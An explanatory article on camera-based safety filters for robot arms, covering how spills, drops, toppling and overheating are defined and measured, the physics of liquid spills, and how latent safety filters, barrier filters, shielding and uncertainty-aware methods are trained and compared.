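# Vision-Based Safety in Robot Manipulation: Spills, Other Failures and the Evidence on Safety Filters

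## Camera-driven robots and the failures they must avoid

Robot manipulation is the use of robots to handle objects, including grasping, lifting, pouring, stacking and putting things away. Factory arms have done this for decades by repeating fixed motions around parts that always arrive in the same place. In kitchens and laboratories, where objects' positions vary, researchers increasingly use a *visuomotor policy*, a learned controller that maps camera images and the robot's joint or gripper readings directly to motions. The policy learns from recorded examples, usually of a person steering the arm by remote control, so nobody programs in each object's position or weight.

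One common type, the *diffusion policy*, starts from random numbers and refines them into a short sequence of arm motions over several passes through a neural network that also takes in the current images. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, trained one on 100 demonstrations of a person lifting an open bag of Skittles off a table without spilling any.

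A *vision-language-action model* starts as a large network trained to relate pictures to text. Engineers then fine-tune it to output robot actions, so that one model can follow many written instructions. The π0 family, as described in *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026), pairs such a network with a smaller "action expert" that generates chunks of continuous motion. One version, π0.5, came out in 2025 and remains a common starting point. Both top entries in that year's BEHAVIOR Challenge, a contest in simulated household tasks, built on it. Developers have also begun to use general-purpose language models for some tasks. The same team's 2026 entry assigns 14 tasks to an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which solved some that the learned policy could not.

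A policy trained by copying demonstrations learns very little about what to avoid. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) point out in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* that a model may never learn the right response to a risky situation if no demonstration contains one. They also found that explicit safety instructions can have little effect on the motions a vision-language-action model produces.

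A *safety filter* is a controller that checks each action of another controller, the *base policy*, and changes any action that would lead to a failure. The base policy may be a learned policy or a person with a joystick. When the filter intervenes, it can hand control to a *fallback policy*, whose only purpose is to steer away from failure.

Many published systems are only *monitors*, which raise an alarm and leave the response to a person or another program. FIPER, the monitor in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025), raises an alarm when two separate warning scores both cross their thresholds. *ActProbe* (2026) describes a monitor that reads only the policy's motion commands and gives alerts before a failure is recognisable by eye. Sentinel, from *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), detects failures as they occur and does not aim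 to predict them. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) does both, with one component that recognises a failure in the current image and another that forecasts the risk of the policy's proposed action.

The survey *Physical AI* (2026) treats monitoring, action filtering and recovery as separate jobs because detection alone cannot prevent harm and a safe stop does not ensure that the task can resume. An arm that stops in front of a person while carrying a mug of coffee still has to find a surface for the mug, and then a person or system has to check that the way is clear before the arm continues.

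A trial with or without a filter can end in three ways:

- *Failure*: the forbidden event happens at some point, whether or not the robot finishes the task.
- *Stall*: no failure occurs, but the robot does not finish the task.
- *Safe success*: the robot finishes the task and no failure occurs.

Papers often write "constraint violation" for a failure and "incompletion" for a stall.

### When an image shows the danger

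A filter needs to recognise a failure well before it happens. Nakamura and colleagues show this in a simulated task where an arm must pick up a green block standing tightly between two red ones. In one recorded attempt of 28 time steps, the gripper hits the red blocks at step 14 hard enough that they are bound to fall, but they don't lie flat until step 28. The *failure set* contains the states in which the failure has already happened. The larger *unsafe set* also includes every state from which no action can prevent the failure, and here the robot enters it 14 steps before the failure. A camera helps a filter only if the images taken before the robot enters the unsafe set differ from those of a harmless attempt, and how much they differ varies greatly between hazards.

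Collision is the easiest failure to guard against, because the gap between a gripper and a wall is visible before contact unless something blocks the view. Engineers can write the constraint as a distance that must stay above zero. Most classical work on safe control assumes a constraint of this kind.

Toppling is also usually visible in advance, since a block leans before it falls. The constraint is more delicate than avoiding collisions, because the robot may touch, push and tilt the red blocks as long as they stay up. However, the image doesn't show weight or friction. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (Seo and Bajcsy, 2026) gives the example of a robot sliding a fried egg from a spatula onto a plate. The same motion may deliver the egg neatly or flip it over, depending on the egg's mass and the amount of oil on the spatula, and the robot observes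 neither.

In a collapse, the arm topples objects indirectly, as when it pulls out a mug and the dishes beside it fall. Tabbara and colleagues list destabilised stacks and heavy items on fragile surfaces among the failures that no fixed distance formula captures. Images taken beforehand show how the objects lean on one another but not how much load each one carries or can bear, so a camera gives partial warning at best.

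A camera can easily see an object fall from a robot's hand, but there may be little warning beforehand. In *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters*, Chuang, Shah and colleagues (2026) had a 16-joint robot hand move a knife, a wineglass, a lightbulb and a rubber duck into thousands of different poses. They report that many drops were hard to anticipate. Awkward grasps failed, but objects also slipped out of grasps that looked stable, after a barely visible change in the motion of a finger.

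A camera can show liquid rising towards the rim of a clear glass, but it can't show the contents of an opaque container until they spill out. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) estimate how much of the uncertainty about whether the current state is safe can be removed by one observation, on a scale from 0 to 1. For rice pouring out of an opaque bottle, a colour image scored 0.96, because a spill is obvious once it has happened. The score does not measure how well a spill can be predicted. A full opaque bottle and an empty one look identical until the first grain falls, which Kim and colleagues call a *prediction gap*.

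Overheating is worse, since a colour camera may miss the failure even as it happens. In the same study, a robot held a pan of wax over a hotplate. Melted patches often appear in colour images of overheated wax, but the link is weak. The colour image scored 0.22 on the same scale, against 0.80 for a thermal camera. Kim and colleagues call this an *estimation gap*. Ordinary accuracy hides it. A simple classifier working from colour images labelled 87% of the frames correctly, but the average of its accuracy on safe frames and its accuracy on unsafe ones was only 63%, where guessing would give 50%. The thermal camera reached 98%.

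Some failures are errors in the order of steps, which no single image can show. A closed box looks the same whether the arm put the padding in before the glassware or forgot it. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses the term *procedural safety* for following the task's order and preconditions, and lists it alongside physical safety, operational safety (stopping when the robot can no longer justifiably continue alone) and semantic safety (hazardous or misread instructions). In a long task, each step can look competent while the risk builds up, and the mistake can become apparent several steps later, when the arm touches something. A filter can catch such errors only if it keeps a record of what the robot has already done.

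### What experimenters count as a failure

"Spilled" and "fell" sound like facts that need no definition. In practice every experiment draws a line somewhere, and the lines differ.

| Hazard and setting | Study | Counts as a failure when | How the study measures it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candy spill, real arm, soft open bag | Nakamura and colleagues | one candy falls out of the bag | candies outside the bag during a run |
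| Rice spill, real arm, opaque bottle | Kim and colleagues | more than 5 grains leave the bottle | grains visible in the colour image |
| Toppling, simulated blocks | Nakamura and colleagues | either red block tilts to within 1 radian of the ground | the simulator's own record, hidden from the robot |
| Overheating, real arm, pan of wax | Kim and colleagues | the average temperature of the wax exceeds 72 °C | brightness of the wax in a thermal image |
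| Drop, robot hand, filter training and simulation tests | Chuang and colleagues | the object is more than 0.3 m from the base of the hand | tracked position of the object |
| Disturbance, simulated tabletop, image-labelling test | Tabbara and colleagues | a named object leaves its initial state through contact, displacement, tilting, toppling or spilling | effects of the robot, of a held object or of anything the robot pushes |

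The threshold for counting a run as a failure can change the failure rate severalfold without any change in the robot's behaviour. Nakamura and colleagues deliberately trained a poor diffusion policy that lifts the candy bag from the wrong end, and ran it 15 times behind their filter. Four runs lost at least one candy, a failure rate of 27%, but three of those lost exactly one. If failure had meant losing more than 5% of the bag, the same 15 runs would have produced one failure, or 7%. Counting any lost candy as a failure also makes the unfiltered policy look better by comparison, because that policy frequently emptied about 85% of the bag and each such spill counts the same as one lost Skittle.

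The exact failure threshold matters more when the measured quantity changes gradually than when it jumps. In the study by Chuang and colleagues, the target positions all lie within about 0.2 m of the base of the hand. A dropped object keeps falling, so anything beyond 0.3 m has fallen, and a threshold of 0.35 m would give nearly the same count. Temperature changes gradually, so the threshold matters more in the wax experiment. The thermal camera there covered the range from 57 to 77 °C, and the filter that used it lifted the pan at an average of roughly 71 °C, just below the 72 °C limit, as a well-tuned filter should. If the same lifts were scored against a limit of 70 °C, many of the successful ones would count as burns.

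One radian is about 57°, so a block that meets the rule of being "within 1 radian of the ground" leans at least 33° from upright. Whether it could still rock back depends on its shape. A block tips over by itself once its centre of mass passes beyond its bottom edge, which happens at about 27° for a block twice as tall as it is wide and at 45° for a cube. The rule therefore counts the tall block as fallen only after its fall has become certain, but it could count a cube as fallen when the cube would still rock back.

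Task tolerances affect success rates in the same way. The unfiltered hand policy that tracked objects by motion capture reached 95.2% of its goals with a tolerance of 2 cm and 0.4 radians, but the success rate for the same runs falls to 75.6% when the tolerance is 1 cm and 0.2 radians.

These thresholds determine both how a learned filter is scored and which of its training examples are labeled as failures. A filter trained to treat six or more grains as a spill isn't trained to prevent the loss of three.

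### The physics of a spill

One of these hazards has a textbook formula, and it shows how much a formula needs to be given. Take an open cylindrical cup with an inner radius R of 4 cm, filled to a height c of 1 cm below the rim, and tilt it slowly. The liquid's surface stays level while the cup turns around it. Measured against the cup, the surface pivots about its own centre: it climbs by R·tan θ at the lower side of the rim and sinks by the same amount opposite. Liquid reaches the rim when the climb uses up the free height:

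tan θ = c / R = 1/4, so θ ≈ 14°

The formula holds as long as liquid still covers the whole bottom of the cup, which here requires a depth of at least 1 cm.

Now keep the cup upright and accelerate it sideways at a steady rate a. The liquid piles up against the rear wall, and its surface settles at an angle whose tangent is a/g, where g is the acceleration of gravity. The limit follows from the same triangle:

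a = g · c / R = 9.81 / 4 ≈ 2.5 m/s²

To avoid a spill, the cup's tilt and the slope that acceleration gives the liquid must together stay within 14°. If the arm holds the cup 5° off upright in the direction that adds to this slope, 9° remain and the steady acceleration limit falls to about 1.6 m/s². Leaning the cup into the motion, as a waiter does with a tray, offsets the slope and raises the limit.

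Real liquid also sloshes, which lowers the limit further. Hynninen and Kyrki (2026), in *Model-Predictive Spill-Free Emergency Stopping for Liquid-Manipulating Robots*, model the liquid as a pendulum hanging in the cup, with the surface always at right angles to the rod. When a sideways acceleration starts abruptly, an undamped pendulum swings past its new resting angle to twice that angle. The surface therefore touches the rim once the resting angle is only 7°, at about 1.2 m/s², half the steady limit. Rhythm matters as well. The pendulum's natural frequency, in radians per second, is

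ω = √( (gξ/R) · tanh(hξ/R) )

where h is the depth of the liquid and ξ ≈ 1.84 is a constant for round containers. For a 4 cm radius and 6 cm of water this comes to about 21 radians per second, or 3.4 swings per second. An arm that shakes at close to that rate builds the wave up even when each push is gentle.

Hynninen and Kyrki tested a water container of this radius on a real seven-joint arm, triggering emergency stops in mid-motion and measuring the largest slosh angle from video. A stopping method that limited jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) but ignored the liquid produced angles of 21° to 26° at a point where the arm was moving partly sideways, and 8° to 10° where it was moving almost vertically. In a cup with 1 cm of free height, all the stops at the sideways point would have spilled. The arm lost about 0.34 m/s of horizontal speed there in roughly 0.7 seconds, an average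 deceleration of 0.5 m/s², which would tilt the surface by only 3° if held steady. The peak braking must have been harder than the average, and the cup was also rotating, but the steady formula alone would have been a poor guide. Stops that accounted for sloshing, with a limit of 5°, produced angles of 5.0° to 6.2°. They took about 0.3 seconds longer at the sideways point and no longer at the other. Freezing the arm, the obvious fallback for a safety filter, can therefore cause a spill.

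Published work on carrying liquids shows that staying within the static tilt limit is necessary but not enough once the cup moves at speed. *Clutter-Aware Spill-Free Liquid Transport via Learned Dynamics* (Abderezaei, Pasricha and colleagues, 2024) computes the largest spill-free tilt from the container's top radius, bottom radius and height, and the height of the liquid. It equates the area of liquid in a side view before and after tilting, which for a straight-sided cup gives the formula above. The motion planner never tilts the container past that angle, and a classifier trained on 700 recorded container movements then slows the motion until it predicts no spill. A real arm moved three kinds of glass around obstacles without a spill or collision in 29 of 30 runs. The one failure was with a glass 70% full, which had the tightest tilt limit, 35°. With the tilt limit kept but the classifier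 replaced by a random choice of jerk, only 2 of 10 runs succeeded, compared with 10 of 10 for the full method.

The tilt limit depends on the free height c, and therefore on the fill level. The 4 cm cup tolerates 7° with half a centimetre free, 14° with 1 cm and 37° with 3 cm. In the transport study, the same wine glass could tilt 39° when 80% full and 65° when 30% full. A camera can estimate the radius and tilt of an opaque bottle, but no image of the outside shows the free height. If the robot plays safe and assumes the bottle is full to the brim, its limit is zero degrees and it cannot move at all. Any other assumption will sometimes be wrong, and the robot will then either spill or refuse to tilt an empty bottle. A weight reading or a touch sensor in the fingers can supply the free height.

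Where the formula does apply, it gives the robot a single number, which is 14° minus the angle between the liquid's surface and the level it would have at rest in the cup. The number is positive while the liquid is inside and negative once it has gone over the rim. Control engineers call this a *margin function*. Nobody has such a formula for the bag of candy. A soft bag has no fixed radius or rim, and its shape changes whenever the gripper moves. The sweets have no level surface, and they jam against one another and then come loose together. Whether they spill also depends on the grip. In the experiments by Nakamura and colleagues, pulling the bag up sharply by its closed end emptied it, moving it from side to side by the same end was harmless if done slowly, and lifting it by the open end was safe. They judged that writing down the failure states, and how the gripper, bag, sweets and table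 act on one another, would be extremely difficult even for someone who knew the exact position of every sweet. So they labelled images of spilled and unspilled candy by hand and trained a classifier to supply the margin.

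## How a safety filter is learned from camera images

Besides a classifier for spilled candy, the filter needs a way to predict what a motion will do to the bag and a way to work out whether the arm could still avoid a spill afterwards. Nakamura and colleagues built both from recorded camera images. They call the result a *latent safety filter* because it computes with the *latent state*, a numerical description of the scene inside a learned model. The filter never needs the position of the bag or of any piece of candy.

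### Predicting what the cameras will show

The team first recorded 1,300 trajectories of the real arm and an open bag of Skittles, with one camera on the wrist and another facing the scene. The arm moved randomly in 1,000 of them, grasped the bag without spilling in 150, and spilled candy while picking up the bag in the other 150. The random motions show how the bag reacts to pushes that demonstrations of the task wouldn't include. The spills were included because a model can't predict an outcome that is missing from its training data. Nobody had to demonstrate the arm saving a bag that was about to spill.

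From these recordings they trained a *world model*, which compresses observations and predicts how they change after an action. For its *encoder*, which turns images into numbers, they used DINOv2 unchanged. Other researchers had already trained this image network on a large collection of pictures. It divides each image into 256 patches and describes each patch with 384 numbers. The *transition model* uses the descriptions of the last three frames, along with the robot's own readings and actions, to predict the description of the next frame. At 15 frames per second, three frames span 0.13 seconds, which is enough to show how fast the bag is moving. A single image can't show this.

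During training, the transition model makes each prediction from recorded frames. The training procedure compares the prediction with the encoder's description of the next recorded image and adjusts the model to reduce the difference. In use, the model has to run on its own output for several steps, so small errors can build up. The later stages therefore run it for only a few steps at a time.

The encoder limits how accurate the filter can be. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) point out in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* that if two situations produce the same latent state, a filter working from that state must treat the same action identically in both. If the action is dangerous in only one of them, the filter either allows it there or blocks it unnecessarily in the other.

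This can happen because the image did not show the difference, as with a full and an empty opaque bottle, or because the encoder discarded it. A better encoder fixes only the second problem. The candy-bag filter also had the first. Nakamura and colleagues show a severe spill on their project page that happened when the bag's open end was hidden from both cameras.

### From labels to a margin

The next step is to label the failures. For each of the 1,300 trajectories, the lead author marked the one frame that separates safe images from images with candy on the table. This took about two and a half hours, or seven seconds per trajectory. One frame is enough because spilled candy stays spilled. The labels don't indicate how close an unspilled bag was to spilling.

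A small network then learns the margin function, positive for safe images and negative for failures. Write m for its output on an image. Training minimises

loss = average over safe images of max(0, δ − m) + average over failure images of max(0, δ + m)

where δ is a small positive number. Take δ = 0.75. A safe image that scores 0.9 adds nothing to the loss, one that scores 0.5 adds 0.25, and one that scores −0.2, on the wrong side of zero, adds 0.95. Failure images work the other way round. Without δ, a network that answered zero to every image would have a perfect loss.

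Once a safe image scores above δ, the loss has no further effect on it. A bag lying flat and a bag hanging at a steep angle both count as safe, and nothing pushes the network to score them differently. The team then squashed the margin into the range from −1 to 1, so images well inside the same class get nearly the same score. The margin is then in effect a yes/no answer, which suits a classifier but causes problems later.

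Mootz and colleagues distinguish three places where the labels can enter the training:

- A classifier learns from the labels on top of a finished world model, as in the candy-bag filter.
- The world model itself learns to predict the labels, so the encoder has a reason to keep what matters for safety. Nakamura and colleagues did this for their simulated toppling blocks.
- A separate encoder learns from the labels alone and works beside an unchanged world model.

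In their own navigation test, the separate encoder led to the fewest blocked safe actions.

Another drawback of labelling by hand is that a new rule needs new labels and a new filter. Tabbara and colleagues train a single filter that takes both an image and a rule written as a sentence, such as an instruction not to disturb a named object. They also tried eleven vision-language models as labellers, asking each whether an image breaks a given rule. Their scheme converts each answer to a fixed positive or negative number, so these labels also produce a yes/no margin.

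### The safety value

The margin describes the present moment. A filter needs the *safety value*, which is the lowest margin the robot will meet from a state if it does its best to stay safe. It obeys a recursion:

V(s) = min{ m(s), max over actions of V(next state) }

The value V of a state is the lower of its own margin and the value of the best next state that any action can reach. If V is negative, failure is unavoidable. Control engineers call this kind of calculation *Hamilton–Jacobi reachability* and used it for decades on systems with a few known variables, such as position and speed.

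A bag of candy with five states can show how the filter works. The gripper holds the closed end. In states 0, 1 and 2, the arm can lift the bag to the next state, lower it to the previous one, or hold it still. In state 3, the candy is already sliding, and every action leads to state 4.

| State | Situation | Yes/no margin | Its safety value | Graded margin | Its safety value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
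| 0 | bag flat on the table | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 1 | closed end slightly raised | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 2 | closed end high, candy still at rest | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 3 | candy sliding, none out yet | 1 | −1 | 0.1 | −0.5 |
| 4 | candy on the table | −1 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

With the yes/no margin, state 4 has margin −1 and leads only to itself, so its value is −1. State 3 has margin 1 because no candy has come out, but its only successor has value −1, so its own value is min{1, −1} = −1. In state 0 the arm can hold still forever, which keeps the margin at 1, so the value is 1. From states 1 and 2 the arm can lower the bag back to state 0, so their values are also 1.

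The failure set contains only state 4. The unsafe set, where the value is negative, contains states 3 and 4. Every image of state 3 is labeled "safe", but the recursion gives the state a negative value by working backwards from the spill.

The recursion has a flaw, which also shows up in the example. Write −1 in all five rows. State 0 now has margin 1 and a best successor worth −1, so its value is −1, as written, and the other rows pass the same check. The recursion therefore accepts a table in which a bag lying flat is already doomed. A learning algorithm could settle on that answer or on something in between. The usual repair is a *discounted* form, with a number γ slightly below 1:

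V(s) = (1 − γ) · m(s) + γ · min{ m(s), max over actions of V(next state) }

With discounting, the table that assigns −1 to every state is no longer a solution, because the recursion gives state 0 the value 1 − 2γ, which is greater than −1. If the margins are bounded, the discounted recursion has exactly one solution.

Discounting gives distant failures less weight. With the yes/no margin, a state in which failure is unavoidable but still n steps away has the value 1 − 2γⁿ. If γ is 0.9, this value becomes positive at seven steps, so the filter would treat a bag seven steps from a certain spill as safe. Nakamura and colleagues set γ to 0.9999, which moves that point to about 6,900 steps. At 15 steps per second, that is nearly eight minutes, far longer than any fall or spill takes.

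### Learning the value without spilling more candy

A problem with five states can be solved by hand, but the candy-bag filter's latent state has 256 × 384 numbers per camera, nearly 200,000 in all, so there are too many possible states to list in a table. Instead, two networks approximate the solution by *reinforcement learning*, which improves a controller by trial and error. The *critic* takes a latent state and an action and estimates the safety value that follows. The *actor* takes a latent state and proposes an action, and is trained to favour actions that the critic scores highly. After training, the critic supplies the safety value and the actor is the fallback policy.

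All the trials take place inside the world model, so no real candy moves. Each trial starts from the encoding of a recorded image. The actor proposes a motion, the transition model predicts the next latent state, and the margin network scores the current one. The critic then moves its estimate towards a target given by the right-hand side of the discounted recursion.

Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up rewards, so later rewards can offset an earlier failure. A safety filter is trained on the minimum instead of the sum, so nothing the arm does after a spill can offset it.

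The trials are short because the predictions gradually stop resembling anything the cameras could have shown. Nakamura and colleagues stopped each trial after 25 steps in a simulated driving task. The critic's estimates can still reflect dangers more than 25 steps ahead, because each estimate builds on the one for the next step. A danger found at the end of one trial can therefore change the estimates for earlier states in other trials.

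This procedure gives the arm a fallback policy that nobody demonstrated. The actor learns which actions keep the bag safe in the transition model's predictions, so if the model mispredicts how candy slides, the actor will learn a rescue that works only in those predictions.

### The switching filter

Once trained, the filter runs alongside a base policy. At every step, the encoder turns the current images into a latent state, and the base policy proposes an action. The transition model predicts the state that this action would produce, and the critic scores that state. A *switching filter* allows the action if the score is above a threshold and otherwise switches to the fallback policy. In the candy-bag experiments, this loop ran 15 times a second.

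In theory the threshold should be zero, where the unsafe set begins. The team used 0.3 for the candy bag and 0.4 for the simulated blocks to leave room for learning errors and delays. Papers often call this type of filter "least-restrictive" because it leaves the base policy alone until the threshold is reached.

Suppose the base policy for the five-state bag always lifts, and the margin is the yes/no one. The filter lets the bag rise from state 0 to state 2. The next lift would lead to state 3, whose value is −1, so the fallback policy takes over and lowers the bag to state 1. The base policy then lifts it back to state 2, and the cycle repeats until time runs out. No candy falls, but the task isn't done, so the run ends in a stall.

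Real arms have more room to move than this, but the mechanism is the same. When the filter intervenes, the fallback policy takes full control from the base policy and does not work toward finishing the task.

### The barrier filter

A gentler rule changes the action only as much as safety needs. A *barrier filter* picks the action closest to the base policy's among those that satisfy

V(next state) ≥ α · V(current state)

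where α is a number from 0 up to, but not including, 1. The rule limits how much of the remaining safety value one step may use up. With α = 0.85, a step may cost at most 15% of it. Control engineers call a function that can play this part a *control barrier function*, or CBF.

The yes/no margin defeats the purpose of the rule. With α set to 0.5, the lifts from state 0 to 1 and from state 1 to 2 both pass because the value stays at 1. In state 2, the next lift would take the value to −1, so the filter blocks it. The filter therefore acts no earlier than the switching filter did, because the value does not fall before then.

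With the graded margin in the table, the filter acts one step earlier, in state 1. The first lift reduces the value from 0.9 to 0.6, which passes because the rule requires at least 0.45. The second lift would reduce it to 0.2, below the required 0.3, so the filter blocks it. The nearest permitted action is to hold still, which is a smaller correction than lowering the bag. The parameter α sets how early the filter acts. At 0.8 it blocks even the first lift, and at 0.3 it does not act until state 2.

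Part of this benefit comes from the margin alone. With graded values, a switching filter with its threshold at 0.3 would also step in at state 1. If it used the yes/no values, it would still switch at state 2 for any threshold from −1 to just under 1. The barrier rule also makes the correction proportionate, keeping as much of the base policy's motion as it can.

That matters more on a real arm than in the five-state example, where a bag held by its closed end cannot be lifted safely. The real arm's action has seven components: three for moving the gripper, three for turning it, and one for opening or closing it. A barrier filter can remove the upward part of a lift and leave the sideways part, so the bag slides along the table.

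Tabbara and colleagues use a rule between the two. When the critic rejects the base policy's action, their filter samples several actions from the fallback policy and several small variations of the rejected action, then executes the one closest to the rejected action that clears a fixed threshold. This keeps the correction small, but the filter still does nothing until the threshold is reached.

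### Training a value that a barrier filter can use

*How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) introduces LatentCBF, which changes the training in two places to get graded margins without graded labels. It keeps yes/no labels because a person can easily say whether candy is on the table but can't put a number on how close an unspilled bag is to spilling.

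The first change is a *gradient penalty* on the margin, an idea from the training of image generators. The new loss has three parts:

- One part raises the average margin of safe images and lowers that of failure images.
- The penalty, (slope − β)², holds the steepness of the margin near a small target β. The training procedure measures the slope at random points on straight lines between a safe latent state and a failed one.
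- The earlier loss, now with δ = 0, keeps the sign right, so that zero still marks the edge of the failure set. The other two parts would not change if someone added a constant to every margin.

The result changes gradually where the ordinary classifier's output jumps. The team also proved that, under certain conditions, limiting how steeply the margin changes limits how steeply the safety value changes.

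The ramp runs through the space of image features, though, where distance doesn't measure danger. Two bags that look alike to the encoder get similar margins, even if one holds candy that is about to come loose. The labels fix where the margin crosses zero, but its height elsewhere depends on how the encoder arranges the images, so a margin of 0.6 doesn't mean twice the distance from a spill that 0.3 does. The barrier rule therefore works as a gradual brake, and the margin shouldn't be read as centimetres or seconds.

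The second change is to the critic's training data. In the original method, the critic learns mostly from the fallback policy's own actions. A fallback policy may never grasp the bag, so the critic rarely learns what happens when the arm drags the bag across the table. This was less of a problem for a switching filter, which only has to detect when to switch to the fallback policy. A barrier filter has to compare many actions close to the base policy's, and the critic has learned least about those actions.

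Inside the world model, Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues therefore use the fallback policy for half of the trials and the base policy, here a diffusion policy, for the other half. Each trial lasts eight steps. In the base policy's trials, the critic's target uses the base policy's next action instead of the best action, which the recursion requires. The estimates near the base policy's actions should tend to be cautious, since they assume that the base policy will keep acting as before.

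A practical drawback is that LatentCBF's critic is trained with one particular base policy. If another policy proposes actions that were rare in that training, the second change would help less. The filter of Nakamura and colleagues needed no knowledge of the base policy, so the same filter could protect a human operator or any learned policy.

### The cost of comparing thousands of actions

No formula gives the best action under the barrier rule, so LatentCBF searches by brute force. At each step it generates 7,600 candidate actions in 19 groups of 400. Most groups run along a line from the base policy's action to the fallback's, or from either of them to no motion. Some groups vary all directions of motion together, and others vary only one. The filter scores the candidates, drops those that break the rule and executes the remaining one nearest to the base policy's action. If none is left,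 the fallback policy takes over.

The obvious way to score a candidate is to predict its result with the world model and then ask the critic about the predicted state. That is affordable for one action but not for thousands. The critic in LatentCBF takes the action as an input, so it can score a candidate directly, without a prediction. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues timed both methods on a graphics card with 48 GB of memory:

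| Candidate actions | World model rolled forward for each | Critic alone |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 41 ms | 0.3 ms |
| 30 | 115 ms | 0.3 ms |
| 50 | out of memory | 1.9 ms |
| 3,800 | out of memory | 4.0 ms |
| 7,600 | out of memory | 9.6 ms |

An arm that decides 15 times a second has 67 ms for each decision. The world model would use most of that time to evaluate ten candidate actions, which is very few for a search in seven dimensions. The critic can score 7,600 in about 10 ms. However, it must have learned the effects of actions during training, because nothing checks its scores against a new prediction at run time. This is another reason the mixed training data matter.

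### Shielding: checking the plan instead of the state

*Model-predictive shielding* uses the world model to predict the outcome of the base policy's plan, and switches to a prepared fallback plan if a failure looks likely. It needs no critic or learned fallback. In the rice-pouring experiment by Kim and colleagues, the base policy plans 16 motions at a time. The world model predicts the latent state after each motion, and a classifier gives the probability that the state is a failure. If the highest probability stays below a threshold, the arm executes the first eight motions and the process repeats.

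The shield checks whether the current plan leads to a failure within the next 16 steps, while the safety value indicates whether any sequence of actions could still prevent one. The shield is much simpler to build because it needs only a world model, a classifier and a fallback that an engineer has written in advance. But it cannot determine whether that fallback will still work when the robot switches to it.

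The five-state bag shows why the arm executes only part of each plan before checking again. Suppose the shield looks two steps ahead and the base policy always lifts. In state 1, the shield predicts states 2 and 3. Neither is a spill, so the plan passes. If the arm executes both lifts, it ends up in state 3, where it can no longer prevent a spill. If it executes one lift and checks again in state 2, the shield predicts states 3 and 4 and stops the arm in time, because state 4 is a spill. The forecast must extend beyond the next check by at least the number of steps a bag takes to spill once the spill is unavoidable.

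With the rice-pouring settings, a shield forecasts 16 steps and executes eight, so its forecast extends only eight steps past the last executed motion. In the simulated block task, the red blocks' fall became unavoidable 14 steps before they lay flat. If steps in the two tasks are comparable, the forecast could end before the blocks had fallen, and the shield could approve a plan that pushes them too far near the end of its first eight motions. A filter with a safety value doesn't have this limit if its critic has learned the value correctly.

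### When the world model has nothing to go on

Every method described so far relies on the world model's predictions, either during training or on the robot. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives an example of how these predictions can go wrong. A simulated car must avoid two regions, but the training data contain no drive into one of them. When the world model predicts such a drive, its images show the car jumping out of the forbidden region to a safe place. A filter trained on these predictions learns to treat the region as safe.

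The same thing can happen to the bag. Suppose the recordings contain no spills, and the world model predicts that from state 3 the candy settles and the bag returns to state 1. With the graded margin, state 3 then gets the value min{0.1, 0.6} = 0.1 instead of the correct −0.5. A switching filter with its threshold at zero would let the arm lift from state 2 to state 3.

Seo and colleagues' method, UNISafe, treats such ignorance as a failure in itself. After training the world model, they train an *ensemble* of small networks, five for manipulation, to predict the next latent state. The networks learn from the same recordings but start from different random settings. Their predictions are similar where recordings are plentiful, but diverge where there are few or none because little data constrains them.

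Some spread is harmless, because some events are random however much data there is. Each network therefore predicts a range as well as a most likely result, and the uncertainty score compares the two kinds of spread:

u = entropy of the five predictions blended together − average entropy of the single predictions

Entropy measures how spread out a prediction is. If all five networks predict the same wide range, blending their predictions doesn't change the range, and u is zero. If each predicts a narrow range in a different place, the blend is much wider than any single prediction, and u is large.

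For example, two networks' predictions might differ by 4 units. With the entropy formula that Seo and colleagues use, u is 0.68, close to the maximum of 0.69 for two networks, if each network estimates its typical error at 1 unit. If each estimates its typical error at 10 units, u is only 0.02, because both error estimates show that the outcome is hard to predict.

UNISafe then changes the margin to

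new margin = min{ m, κ · (ε − u) }

where κ is a positive constant and ε a threshold that the team sets from held-out recordings, so that familiar motions rarely exceed it. As soon as u is above ε, the margin is negative, whatever the predicted image looks like. The recursion handles the rest. In the bag example, every way out of state 3 now counts as a failure, so state 3 gets a negative value and the filter blocks the lift that leads there. The fallback policy trains on the same margin, so it learns to keep to motions that the recordings cover.

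On the robot there are three possible outcomes at each step:

- If the safety value after the base policy's action is high enough, the arm carries out that action.
- If it is too low, and the ensemble's uncertainty about the fallback action is within the threshold, the fallback policy takes over.
- If even the fallback action is too uncertain, the robot halts and waits for a person.

The filter halts the robot in situations it can't steer out of, such as a scene that looks nothing like the training images. Halting is a sensible last resort for a robot pulling blocks from a Jenga tower, the hardware task Seo and colleagues chose. It is less obviously safe for a robot carrying a full cup, because Hynninen and Kyrki measured sloshing after emergency stops.

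The extra computation is fairly small. Seo and colleagues report that the system computes the latent state and its uncertainty in under 0.1 seconds on an ordinary desktop computer, and that the ensemble uses 2 to 4 GB of graphics memory. Training five full world models would take far more computation. It would also be less stable, because the latent states the networks predict would keep changing during training.

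More computing power does not remove two limitations. The filter will block a harmless motion that is missing from the recordings, because it counts that motion as a failure. The five networks are also trained on the same recordings, so if the data are misleading about how a heavier bag behaves, all five may make the same wrong prediction with a low uncertainty score. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that a familiar transition does not guarantee a correct prediction.

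*When World Models Lie* (2026) describes a filter that checks for errors in the world model's predictions while the robot is running. After each step, it compares the latent state that the world model predicted with the one that the encoder computes from the new images. The filter uses recent errors to set the size of a region around each new prediction, then takes the lowest safety value in that region.

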